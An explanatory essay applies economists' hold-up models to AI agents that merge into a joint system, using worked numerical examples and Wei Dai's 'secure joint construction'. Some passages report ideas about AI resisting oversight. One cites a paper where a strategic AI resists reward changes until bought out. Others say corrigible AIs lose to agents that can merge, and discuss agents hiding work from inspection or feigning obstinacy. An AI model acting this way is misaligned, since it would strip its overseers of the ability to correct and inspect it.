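# Hold-up problems when rival AI agents make merger-specific investments

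## The hold-up problem and what it means for two merging AI agents

Hold-up occurs when one party uses another's sunk investment to extract better terms than they had agreed. It can do this because the investment would lose most of its value outside the deal and the contract leaves enough unsettled to reopen the price. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s, mainly to explain why firms own some of their suppliers and only sign contracts with others. The same problem could arise when two AI agents with different goals agree to build one system together, if one has to commit resources before the terms are secure. Hardly anyone has modelled that case, so what economics implies for merging agents is mostly inferred from work on buyers, suppliers and firms.

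### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to explain the hold-up problem. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of the press $5,500 a day. The owner's costs are $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day for the machine itself, spread over its life, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use the press where it is. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would be worth only $1,000 a day.

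Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is poor and offer only a little over $3,500. The owner loses nearly $2,000 a day at that price, but will probably still accept because it can't recover the $4,000 and nobody else offers more.

The publisher captures a quasi-rent, which is the amount an investment earns in its intended use beyond what it would earn in its next best use. If the alternative is moving the press away, the quasi-rent is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. The publisher can take only $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 of that, because the owner would switch to the second publisher at any offer below $3,500. Without a second publisher, it could take the whole $3,000. The second publisher's bid is the owner's outside option, meaning what a party gets if the deal falls through, and a better outside option leaves less for the other side to take.

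The press owner can also hold up the newspaper. A newspaper cannot easily wait for its printing, so the owner can allege breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Book publishers can plan further ahead and use a press almost anywhere in the country.

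### Specific assets and incomplete contracts

Klein and colleagues credit the economist Oliver Williamson with analysing the same bargaining position earlier, in a 1971 article and in his book *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). They attribute the phrase "hold up" to Victor Goldberg, who had used it in writing about government regulation. Their own phrase was "the appropriation of quasi-rents". Klein later treated the two phrases as synonyms in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988).

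The exposure comes from what Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, calls asset specificity. By his definition, an asset is specific when it is a durable investment in one particular deal and would be worth much less in any other use or to any other partner. A general-purpose truck or airplane is expensive and durable but not specific, because its owner can use it to work for somebody else. A die that stamps body parts for one model of Ford, an example from Klein and colleagues, is specific because it has almost no other customer. Skills can be specific too. Williamson quotes the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall on a head clerk whose departure might cost his firm several times his salary, though he probably could not get half that salary elsewhere.

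Specific investment makes the parties to a contract depend on each other. At first, many suppliers may bid, and the buyer can play them off against one another. The winner then buys special equipment and learns the work, and after that neither side can cheaply replace the other. Williamson calls this shift from many bidders to two locked-in parties the fundamental transformation. As a result, someone who struck a fair bargain in a competitive market can face a monopolist a year later, even if the market has not changed.

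A contract that reliably bound both sides to the original price would make the lock-in harmless. Hold-up therefore also requires an incomplete contract, one that leaves some later events or actions unsettled or rests on facts no enforcer can check. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, traces these gaps to bounded rationality: people intend to act rationally but cannot foresee everything and write it down, so every complex contract has gaps. He considers them dangerous only when a large disturbance hits parties who depend on each other.

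Better foresight does not remove unverifiable facts. Watson and Wignall (2010), in *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, give the example of a public-relations firm that designs a logo for a health-care provider. A court can check whether the logo is on the provider's website, but it cannot tell what the logo is worth to the provider. Economists call this value observable but not verifiable, because both parties know it but cannot prove it to whoever enforces the contract. The parties in Watson and Wignall's model anticipate each other's moves correctly, but hold-up can still arise because they can renegotiate, replacing the agreed terms with new ones that both accept once circumstances have changed.

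A very capable AI agent might write contracts with far fewer of the gaps Williamson has in mind. But its intelligence alone would not let an outside enforcer check what the two agents know about each other's work. Williamson similarly argues that agreements between firms require the arbiter, and not only the two parties, to know the facts.

### Merging two agents

Two AI agents merge by building a successor, called the joint system, and handing their resources over to it. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that AI agents could do this with little effort. The agents agree beforehand on compromise terms, which set the share of the joint system's resources that will serve each agent's goals. One agent may first have to make a merger-specific investment, which is an investment in the joint system that loses most of its value if the merger fails. For example, it might train a component that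 fits only the joint design. Each agent's outside option is what it gets if the merger does not happen.

It might seem more natural to state the terms as a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities and let the joint system maximise that. Suppose, though, that each agent's utility rises in proportion to the resources spent on its goals, by *a* per unit for agent A and by *b* per unit for agent B. If A's goals have weight *w* and receive a fraction *s* of total resources *R*, the joint system maximises

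*R* × [*w a s* + (1 − *w*) *b* (1 − *s*)].

This is a straight line in *s*, so its highest point is at one end. A gets everything if *wa* is larger than (1 − *w*)*b*, and B gets everything if it is smaller. If the two are equal, every split scores the same, so no choice of weights singles out, say, a 60/40 division. Diminishing returns could make such a division optimal, but two agents that want a particular division do better to write down the shares.

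### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the problem. Agents A and B would each get 40 alone. The joint system is worth 80 without A's investment, so merging alone gains nothing. With the investment, which costs A 25, it is worth 120. The net value is then 120 − 25 = 95, which is 15 more than the agents would get separately, and they agree to split that gain evenly. A's resource share is to be worth 72.5, or 47.5 after the cost of the investment, and B's is to be worth 47.5.

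A spends the 25. B has not yet handed over its resources, and it now asks for new terms. If the talks fail, each agent falls back on its 40, and A's 25 is lost in any case. The two are therefore bargaining over a surplus of 120 − 80 = 40, where 80 is the sum of the two outside options. With equal bargaining power each agent takes its outside option plus half the surplus:

A's share = 40 + (120 − 80)/2 = 60.

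The formula omits the 25 that A invested. A made the whole investment but receives only half of what it produced, which leaves A with 35, less than it had alone.

| What happens | A's share | A, net of its cost | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investment, no merger | none | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A invests and the agreed terms hold | 72.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| A invests, then equal bargaining | 60 | 35 | 60 | 95 |
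| A invests, then B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 40 | 15 | 80 | 95 |

In the last row, B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it offers A no more than A's outside option. Watson and Wignall point out that, for risk-neutral parties, equal bargaining gives the same average result as a coin toss over which agent makes such an offer. With the coin toss, A would get 40 half the time and 80 the other half.

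All three rows with an investment add up to 95, so once A has invested, hold-up moves value from A to B without reducing the total. But if A foresees the hold-up, it compares the 35 it would get by investing with the 40 it would keep otherwise, does not invest, and the merger fails. Both agents stay at 40 and miss out on the gain of 15, half of which would have been B's. B would therefore promise in advance to leave the terms alone if it could make A believe the promise.

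So the main loss from hold-up is the merger that never happens, which an observer looking for broken agreements would miss. Klein and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the Ford dies, arguing that if the designs and the dies had separate owners, neither owner would invest. Klein and colleagues expect parties that do go ahead to choose less specialised equipment and keep standby facilities they would otherwise not need.

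Hold-up does not always stop the investment. If the investment cost 15 instead of 25, A would net 45 even after B reopened the terms, so A would invest. At a cost of 25, A needs enough bargaining power to take at least 62.5 per cent of the surplus of 40. Watson and Wignall derive the same kind of condition for a trade in which the investor also controls delivery. In that setting, efficient investment fails when its cost exceeds the investor's bargaining share of the value it creates.

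Paying A up front does not help. If B pays A 5 before the work starts, A keeps the 5 whether or not it invests, so investing still leaves it 5 worse off than not investing.

The example assumes that B can still refuse to complete the merger, perhaps because the agreement lets it withdraw if A's contribution falls short and no enforcer can judge whether it has. B has reason to want such a clause. The agreed terms give A about 60.4 per cent of the joint system. If they bound B whatever A did, A could skip the investment and take 48.3 of the 80, slightly more than it nets by investing, leaving B with 31.7. Giving A slightly more than 62.5 per cent would make investing its better option, provided something could hold B to those terms.

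Any arrangement that reliably gave A between 65 and 80 after it invested would leave neither agent worse off than alone. Economists have three standard candidates. The first is integration, which gives one party the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract sets no rule. The second is hostages, which are things of value that a party would lose if it broke or reopened the agreement. The third is long-term contracts. These include option contracts, which let one party choose, after seeing the investment, whether to complete the deal at a price fixed beforehand.

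### Hold-up without deceit

Williamson bases his account on opportunism, which he defines in his 1985 book as "self-interest seeking with guile". The term covers lying and cheating, but he more often means subtler behaviour, such as withholding or distorting information. He contrasts it with simple self-interest, where the parties bargain for all they can get but state their positions truthfully and keep to the rules. Klein and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean one side's failure to fulfil the contract when the other side did not anticipate that failure.

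Critics found this view of people bleak, and some sociologists argued that mutual dependence breeds trust rather than cheating. In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson (1993) grants that most people are not opportunistic most of the time. He argues that safeguards protect this majority from a determined minority, and that parties who foresee the hazard will offer better prices to partners who provide safeguards. His main argument is that if two parties could make a self-enforcing promise to disclose everything relevant and to cooperate when surprises came, gaps in their contract would do no harm.

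That last point applies to merging agents better than the talk of guile does. In the worked example, B conceals nothing. Both agents know that A has invested and what the joint system is worth, and B asks for as much as its bargaining position allows. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, describe a case that is just as open. A supplier spends $8,000 to adapt a unit for one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. The customer then offers $1,000. The supplier has no other buyer, so it accepts and loses $7,000 instead of $8,000. A supplier who expects this does not adapt the unit, and a net gain of $4,000 is lost even though nobody has lied or acted out of ill will.

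In 1985 Williamson remarked in passing that robots are obedient without social conditioning, at least within a limited range, and that obedience would greatly simplify economic organisation. Obedience would have this effect only if both parties took orders from the same source. An AI agent that faithfully pursues its own goals, or those of the people it works for, has a reason to reopen the terms as soon as its partner's investment is sunk, unless keeping agreements is itself one of those goals or the losses from reopening the terms exceed the gains. For B in the example, those losses would have to exceed 12.5, the difference between the 60 it can bargain for and the 47.5 it agreed to.

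## The argument that AI agents could merge cheaply, and where hold-up enters it

The idea that AI agents could merge at little cost goes back at least to *trade or merge?*, a short message that Wei Dai sent to a mailing list in July 2008 (Dai 2008). It starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs, which are the losses when the people running a firm do not act in its owners' interest.

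Dai thinks that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging would suit them much better than it suits companies. They would merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and physical assets. They would only have to check once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goals. They would have no managers to monitor afterwards, so they would avoid the continuing agency costs of a merged company. He says that checking a machine while building it seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

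Dai writes that if this is right, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent in charge of everything, because that would capture all the gains from cooperation. He is less sure about minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt a common utility function, but someone has to check that every member does, and Dai suggests a trusted third party. The process might then stop at two groups, because no third party would be left to check the last deal.

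### Mergers that an AI would refuse

Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described cases in which rational AIs would refuse such a merger. In the first, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. A merged AI that maximised the sum of the two scores would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this, so it would agree to merge only if the merger gave it close to a 50 per cent chance of success. One later suggestion was to set the weights by a lottery agreed beforehand, which would give each side a chance of success.

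In the second case the AIs disagree about facts. They find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 if spent elsewhere. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own guess and would pay to try it. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. It would expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from either guess, less than the 2 the dollar is worth elsewhere, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs therefore prefer to stay separate.

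Dai later dropped the weighted average in favour of cooperative game theory, which studies the deals that parties can reach when they can enforce their agreements. He reasoned that only a cooperative solution guarantees each AI enough incentive to merge. He meant the incentive an AI has before it has spent anything, when it compares the whole merger with staying out.

### Secure joint construction

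The 2008 message did not explain how two AIs that distrust each other would build the third one. Dai later answered this by adapting Tim Freeman's idea for how an AI could prove its source code to a stranger. The AI builds a new version of itself from scratch while the stranger watches, then hands its resources to the new version. Dai pointed out that two AIs could merge the same way. They exchange proposals until they agree on a program, build a machine to run it while each monitors the work, transfer everything they have to the machine and shut down. He called this secure joint construction. It would let AIs enforce agreements without a third party such as a court, so it also addresses his earlier worry about the last two groups.

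He sketched a simple model of it. A construction service receives a program from each player and builds one machine for each different program. Each player then chooses whether to transfer its resources to the machine built from its program, which then plays on the player's behalf. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Both players can submit a program that cooperates if everyone has transferred their resources and cheats otherwise. If they do, neither can gain by refusing to transfer.

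Two commenters on Dai's proposal worked out which agreements a procedure like this could enforce. The condition turned out to be simple. Call a player's security level the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. If the levels are *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub>, the players can enforce any feasible outcome (*u*<sub>A</sub>, *u*<sub>B</sub>) in which

*u*<sub>A</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *v*<sub>B</sub>.

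If a player backs out, the joint machine can punish that player by holding its payoff down to its security level, so no player gains by backing out of an outcome that gives it at least that much.

One commenter doubted the handover because someone has to transfer first, and compared the situation to two people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three. Dai replied that the agents could program the machine so that neither loses by transferring. If only one agent transfers, the machine acts exactly as that agent would have acted. It carries out the cooperative plan only when both have transferred. Another suggestion was to transfer resources gradually and in plain view. The sceptical commenter answered that a partial loss is still a loss, and that some things, such as privileges and obligations towards outsiders, cannot be transferred gradually.

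The same commenter said that rebuilding might be costly, or infeasible for agents separated by great distances. Dai agreed, and said this was why he had tried to make clear that the technology was "being assumed into existence". He also said explicitly that he wanted to do away with courts and was leaving bargaining as a separate problem.

### Low-cost coordination and the values handshake

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argues that AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by merging their utility functions. He concludes that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, whereas the economist Robin Hanson had hoped they would rely for this on the same laws that protect human property. Dai also expects corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change them,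 to be at a disadvantage against competitors that can merge, because a corrigible AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or not in the same way.

A similar idea has become known as a values handshake. The entry *Values handshakes* in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, defines it as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences and takes its example from the writer Scott Alexander. A human-built AI that wants paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. War would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to face a third party. If both agree that the first would win with 60 per cent probability, they can instead rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander prefers this to dividing the universe by treaty, because the merged AI can use each resource where it works best and present a united front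 to outsiders. (The agents would have to write the mix itself into the new AI, since weights of 60 and 40 on the two goals would not reliably produce it.)

The idea has also come up in discussions of states. In the comments on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one reader proposed that the United States and China jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence and thought this would solve the problem of enforcing a deal. Another called it essentially a values handshake. A third preferred an agreement not to build a superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely.

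### Objections to cheap merging

Some critics say that the hard part of cooperation is deciding how to divide the gains, and that merging doesn't help with this. Their examples range from children fighting over a toy to war. Defenders reply that enforcement is usually the larger obstacle. In their example, everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each side a trillion dollars. The countries could roll a ten-sided die with the same odds instead and save the money. But if nothing binds A to the result, it will attack whenever it loses the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. B could surrender in return for compensation, but A could then seize the compensation along with everything else.

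That last possibility is very close to hold-up, because B takes a step it cannot undo and A then takes back what it gave in exchange. The example supports the defenders' point that enforcement matters, but also shows that enforcement has to be in place before the irreversible step. One participant who considered enforcement easy for AIs admitted that bargaining was still unsolved, and that the hardest part was separating it from extortion. It is hard to say whether demanding better terms after a partner has invested would count as bargaining or extortion.

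Another objection is that AIs may have nothing to merge, because a neural network need not contain an explicit utility function, and whatever plays that role may be hard to separate from the rest of the network. Dai replies that AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values and optimise a weighted average of the outputs. If some designs make this impossible, he expects AIs with separable values to outcompete them. Others add that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate compromise values and train a successor on them. A merger would then still be possible but harder to verify, since the agents could not check the successor against a formula. Sceptics have compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans, and argue that researchers would first need much better tools for interpreting networks.

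Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, accepts that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people do, but he disputes the timing. He notes that current AIs cannot merge. He treats the ability to coordinate as a matter of degree and expects it to grow gradually. By the time humans hand over control of the world to AIs, he expects that ability to be only modestly above the human level and very far from perfect. Until then, he thinks, agents with different values and unequal power will mostly rely on law, compromise and trade, as people do. The reply to Barnett is that gradual growth does not stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent.

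Both could be right, but the period Barnett describes matters more for hold-up. The most exposed agents are those that can design a joint system and verify parts of it but cannot yet make every promise binding. Agents that coordinated perfectly would agree on binding terms at once, and agents that could barely coordinate would not attempt a merger.

### What has been written about hold-up and AI

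No published work appears to analyse hold-up between merging AI agents by name, but the closest works each cover part of the problem. Yao and colleagues study hold-up between an AI buyer and an AI seller that stay separate. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes, among the things AIs might bargain over, a jointly trained successor's model spec, the document that sets out how the successor should behave.

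*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) discusses hold-up and renegotiation between people and an AI they have built. The designers have to specify the AI's reward before they know enough. If they later find a better one, a strategic AI may resist the change until they have "bought out" its interest in the old reward. The old reward sets the terms of that bargaining and gives the AI its leverage. An agent whose partner has invested in a joint system has a different kind of leverage, because the partner will lose its investment if the project fails.

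Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows who would otherwise win them all. In the paper's example, the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, while an even split would give each 5,000. Each side values resources logarithmically, so every doubling is worth the same. If each is equally likely to win, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both greatly prefer to share.

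A side that has probability *p* of winning prefers the even split as long as *p* × ln 10,000 is less than ln 5,000, or up to about *p* = 0.92. If its chances later rise above that, it would do better to break the deal, and Forethought warns that a party confident of taking most resources would have a strong reason to defect. The deal then fails because one side's outside option has improved, whether or not anyone has invested anything. Hold-up can occur even when both outside options stay the same, because one side has already invested in something that is valuable only under the deal.

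### Between the agreement and the handover

Dai compares two agents that keep trading with each other to a single merged agent. But merging is itself a trade. Until both agents have handed over their resources, they are separate parties who need some way to enforce their agreement. This hardly matters if merging is quick and uses no resources, but it starts to matter when one agent has to spend resources before the merger is complete.

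In the example of agents A and B, who would each get 40 alone, A spends 25 on a component in return for terms worth 72.5 to A and 47.5 to B. Suppose that after A builds the component, B says it will only help construct a system that gives them 60 each. Secure joint construction would still work as Dai describes. Both agents could confirm that the system will divide its resources 60–60, but this would not resolve their dispute over which terms to put in it.

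The result about security levels doesn't help A either. After A has spent its 25, each agent can still guarantee itself 40, so the procedure can enforce any division of the 120 that gives both at least 40, whether or not it compensates A for the 25. The possible divisions include the original 72.5–47.5, but also 60–60 and 40–80.

Dai's fallback rule covers a different danger, that B will keep its own resources after A has transferred everything. Suppose the agents build the machine on the original terms, and B then refuses to transfer unless they build another with an even split. Under the rule, the first machine acts as A would have acted. A would rather have 60 than 40, so the machine accepts. To protect A, the machine would have to reject any new terms. B would then get 47.5 by transferring or 40 by refusing, so it would transfer. Whether agents can commit not to renegotiate is a hard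 question in contract theory, and access to each other's code does not automatically settle it.

If A and B could fix binding terms before A invested, there would be no hold-up. The terms would have to depend on A's contribution, since A would otherwise do slightly better by skipping the work. They might give A its 72.5 if the component works and half of the 80 if A contributes nothing. A would then invest, because it would net 47.5 by investing and 40 by not investing. AI agents might have an advantage over firms in setting such terms. A court usually cannot judge how much a component is worth to the other side, but a joint system could test the component and set A's share by the result. Before A began the work, the agents would need a test that tracks the component's value closely and a machine they both trusted to apply it.

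This circularity has already come up in the debate about AI mergers. One participant suggested that an AI could make a promise credible by building a successor that contains the promise while the other AI watches. Another replied that the two would then have to create a merged superintelligence just to start bargaining.

The agents could avoid much of the trouble by merging before they build the component. They would build a basic joint system, hand everything over to it on agreed terms, and let it use the common resources to build the component. After it spent the 25, 95 would remain, and each agent's goals could receive 47.5. Neither agent would have anything left to withhold as a threat. But this works only for spending that can wait until the joint system exists. Its design, the tools that let each agent inspect it, and a first version that runs all require spending before then. B may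 also refuse to hand over its resources until it has seen A's component work, in which case A has to spend the 25 while B is still free to walk away.

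## How sunk compute, shared data and transferred capability change the bargaining

In the example of agents A and B, the 25 that A spends on a component changes only the value of the joint system, so each agent could still get 40 alone. Many investments would also change the agents' outside options. A might be able to resell some of what it bought, or B might be able to keep using what A built if the merger failed. These effects can determine whether A invests.

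### What an agent gets back from investing

Let *V* be the value of the joint system and let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> be the two outside options, all measured after A has invested. Equal bargaining then gives A

*d*<sub>A</sub> + (*V* − *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2 = (*V* + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2.

A's return on investing is the change in this amount. It equals half of what the investment adds to the joint value, plus half of what it adds to A's own outside option, minus half of what it adds to B's:

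½ Δ*V* + ½ Δ*d*<sub>A</sub> − ½ Δ*d*<sub>B</sub>.

A invests only if this return exceeds the cost. In the original example, the component adds 40 to the joint value and nothing to either outside option, so A's return is 20. The component costs 25, so A will not invest.

*Investments in physical capital, relationship-specificity, and the property rights approach* (Schmitz, 2013) uses the same bargaining rule in a model where two parties invest in an asset that one of them owns. If they fail to agree, the owner can still earn a fraction λ of what the asset would have earned them together, and the other party gets nothing. The owner receives ½(1 + λ) of each unit of value it adds, and the other party receives ½(1 − λ) of each unit that it adds. When λ is 1, the owner invests efficiently and the other party invests nothing, because the owner can keep using everything the other party contributes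 even if they fail to agree.

### Compute that A can take back

If the merger fails, A can rent out or use the processors it bought for the project, but it can't recover processor time spent training a component that fits only the joint design. Suppose A could recover 15 of the 25 on exit. Its outside option rises to 55, and the surplus to bargain over falls to 120 − 95 = 25. A then gets 55 + 12.5 = 67.5, or 42.5 after its costs. It invests because this is more than the 40 it would get alone.

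A only needs the option of leaving with the 15. It never recovers that amount, because the merger goes ahead and the joint system uses the hardware. B gets 52.5, less than the 60 it could extract from a partner with nothing to recover. But that partner would not have invested, and B would have stayed at 40, so B also gains from A's ability to leave.

A breaks even if it can still recover 10 of the 25 when B reopens the terms. If A pays for processor time as training proceeds, B therefore does better to wait until A has used most of the budget.

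### Data and capability that B can keep

Now suppose A contributes a dataset or a training method, and B keeps a copy if the merger fails. The copy is worth 20 to B, so B's outside option rises from 40 to 60. The surplus falls to 120 − 100 = 20, A's share is 40 + 10 = 50, and A nets 25, much less than the 40 it would have had by staying out.

Even with more bargaining power, A would not find this investment worthwhile. If A could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would still have to leave B with 60, so A would get 60 and net 35. A's contribution adds 40 to the joint system, but B can get 20 of that without completing the merger. A can therefore gain at most the other 20, which is less than the 25 it spent.

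A's position is even worse if it has wound down its own capacity in the meantime, for example by halting training of its next model or giving up computing contracts it no longer expected to need. If A's outside option falls to 25, its share is 25 + (120 − 85)/2 = 42.5 and it nets 17.5. This loss would not appear in an account of what A spent on the merger, since A paid nothing to give up its alternatives.

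| Effect of A's investment | A's outside option | B's outside option | A's share | A, net of the 25 | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outside option changes | 40 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| A can recover 15 | 55 | 40 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 52.5 |
| B can keep something worth 20 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 25 | 70 |
| B can keep 20 and A has wound down | 25 | 60 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 77.5 |

If an investment is partly recoverable and partly copyable, A gains by investing only when it can recover over 10 more than B can keep. An agent that contributes mostly hardware is therefore in a much stronger position than one that spends the same amount but contributes mostly knowledge.

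These figures depend on how outside options enter the bargaining. Schmitz mentions other models that use the outside-option principle, which treats an outside option only as a minimum, so the agents split the whole 120 evenly unless one of them could get more than 60 by leaving. An agent that could get 55 by leaving would not leave, because staying brings 60. A would then net 35 in every row of the table, and being able to recover 15 would no longer lead it to invest.

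The half-and-half rule fits better when the talks could collapse at any moment, or when the agents can use their alternatives while they negotiate. B can use its copy of the data during the talks, which probably strengthens its position. Hardware helps A in the same way if A can rent it out week by week, but much less if A can't use it for anything else without first abandoning the merger.

### Why information cannot be taken back

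The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has the information without having paid. If the buyer then refuses to pay, the seller cannot take back a method the way it could take back a machine.

Firms that do research together each face this problem with the other. Rosenkranz and Schmitz, in *Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights in Dynamic R&D Alliances*, model partners who each decide how much effort to invest and whether to disclose their know-how. They assume that a partner can't take back know-how once it has disclosed it. As a result, the best ownership arrangement may change during the alliance.

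Rosenkranz, in *To Reveal or Not to Reveal*, asks whether such partners would cooperate at all. In her model, two firms with private know-how decide whether to form a research joint venture and reveal what they know, and then compete for a patent. If a firm would help its rival by being the only one to reveal its know-how, not cooperating is always an equilibrium. Cooperation is also possible when these spillovers are low, but when they are high, not cooperating can be the only equilibrium, at least if the patent race works like a second-price auction with a minimum research requirement.

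Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi link this reluctance to hold-up. Partners often cannot foresee what knowledge a project will create or separate it from what they already knew, so they cannot commit to exploiting it together. Either can demand new terms by threatening to walk away. A firm that expects to be in the weaker position may therefore share less or refuse to collaborate.

Merging agents would have a particular reason to disclose a great deal, because Wei Dai's secure joint construction requires each agent to check the system they build together, and B can hardly verify A's component without learning something about it. A could let B test the component through an interface and withhold its inner workings. That would reveal less, but B would be less sure of what it was getting and might train an imitation on the component's outputs. B could promise to delete what it had learned if the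 merger failed, but it would have to prove that no copy remained.

A could also design the component so that it works only inside the joint system, and Schmitz finds a reason to do something similar. In his model, the parties can choose how specific their investments are. If one party's investments are more productive, they make that party the owner and give up some of the asset's value outside the relationship. This encourages the less productive party to invest, because its contribution does less to strengthen the owner's bargaining position. In one example, where the other party's investments are 70 per cent as productive as the owner's, the best choice leaves about a third of the value available after a breakdown.

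If A could make its data useless to B outside the merger, A's net payoff would rise from 25 back to 35, which is still below 40. Making the component more specific solves the copying problem but leaves A exposed to ordinary hold-up.

### Hiding the investment

So far B has been able to see what A has done. Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, shows that hiding the investment can restore the incentive to make it. In his model, a buyer can invest to make a good worth more to itself, and the seller then makes all the offers. If the seller cannot see the investment and can revise its price frequently, the buyer invests efficiently. The buyer only recovers its cost, however, because the seller still takes all the surplus.

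A simpler case with a single offer shows that both conditions matter. Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, works through an example with two possible values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the good is worth 40 to the buyer, or 80 if the buyer has spent 25. A seller who knows the value charges all of it, so the buyer does not invest. If the seller does not know the value, the buyer can't always invest, because the seller would then charge 80. The buyer won't choose never to invest either, because the seller would then charge 40 and investing would be profitable.

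In equilibrium the buyer invests half the time and the seller charges 80 with probability 0.375. The investment creates an expected gain of ½ × (40 − 25) = 7.5. But the sale fails when the seller asks 80 from a buyer who has not invested, which costs ½ × 0.375 × 40 = 7.5 on average and cancels the gain. The buyer still expects nothing and the seller still expects 40, as if investment were impossible. Frequent offers help because a seller whose price is too high can quickly try a lower one.

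Krähmer finds that investment can be efficient even with a single offer if the cost of investing rises steeply. Suppose the buyer chooses its probability of reaching the higher value, and each increase in that probability costs more than the last. The seller asks 80 only if the probability is above one half. If costs rise steeply enough that the efficient probability is below one half, the seller always asks 40, so the buyer keeps the whole return and invests the efficient amount. Krähmer suggests that rising costs are realistic in research, where further progress gets harder and harder.

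Two agents that can inspect each other's code, hardware and training records would lose this protection, and they might try to regain some of it. *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information and the Hold-up Problem* (Skrzypacz, 2004) shows that parties may choose investments that give them more private information even when this lowers the total surplus. By the same logic, an agent might build a component that is hard to inspect even if a more transparent one would work better.

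However, secrecy only helps with some investments. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, point out that Gul's result concerns selfish investments, which lower the investor's own costs or raise the value of the deal to the investor. If a seller's investment raises the value to the buyer, hiding it removes the incentive to invest, because the buyer will not pay more for an improvement it cannot see. A's component makes the joint system more valuable to both agents, so A would usually want B to see it. A might still want to hide a more efficient way of doing its own part of the work, or that it has wound down its own capacity. Mutual inspection therefore probably harms merging agents less than Gul's result alone would suggest.

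### Reputations for obstinacy

Pei and Vairo also question whether hiding a selfish investment works when bargainers care about looking stubborn. In their model, a seller can secretly adopt a technology that lowers its production cost. The buyer then offers a price, and if the seller asks for more, each waits for the other to give in. Either side has a small chance of being an obstinate type that never changes its offer, so an ordinary bargainer can gain by refusing to move, because the other side may mistake it for an obstinate one.

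Suppose the product is worth 100 to the buyer, and the seller can spend 25 to cut its production cost from 60 to 20. If the buyer can see whether the seller has invested, they trade almost at once at a price halfway between the production cost and 100. Investing therefore lowers the price from 80 to 60 and raises the seller's profit on the sale from 20 to 40. The seller gains only 20 of the 40 it saves, so it won't spend 25. A has the same problem in the original example.

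If the buyer can't see the investment, it has to choose between offering 80 and offering 60. Either kind of seller would accept 80 immediately. An offer of 60 gives the buyer a better deal from a seller that has adopted, but a seller whose cost is still 60 gains nothing by accepting it, so that seller demands the full 100 and waits. By Pei and Vairo's formula, the resulting delay destroys half of the 40 that the two could have shared.

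The lower offer attracts the buyer only if adoption is likely enough and the saving exceeds half of the surplus available under the old technology, or 20 in this example. With a saving of 40, the seller adopts only about half the time, even though adoption is efficient. With a saving below 20 and a cost lower than the saving, it would almost always adopt. A more valuable technology can therefore be less likely to be adopted. This is discouraging for AI agents because secrecy fails to protect the most valuable investments.

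Inspection could remove this kind of delay. An agent that could read its partner's code might see what the partner's costs were and whether it was truly obstinate or only pretending. But the agents would then be back in the case where both know everything, in which they agree quickly and the investor keeps half of what it creates. An agent might also respond to inspection by making itself truly obstinate and letting its partner verify this.

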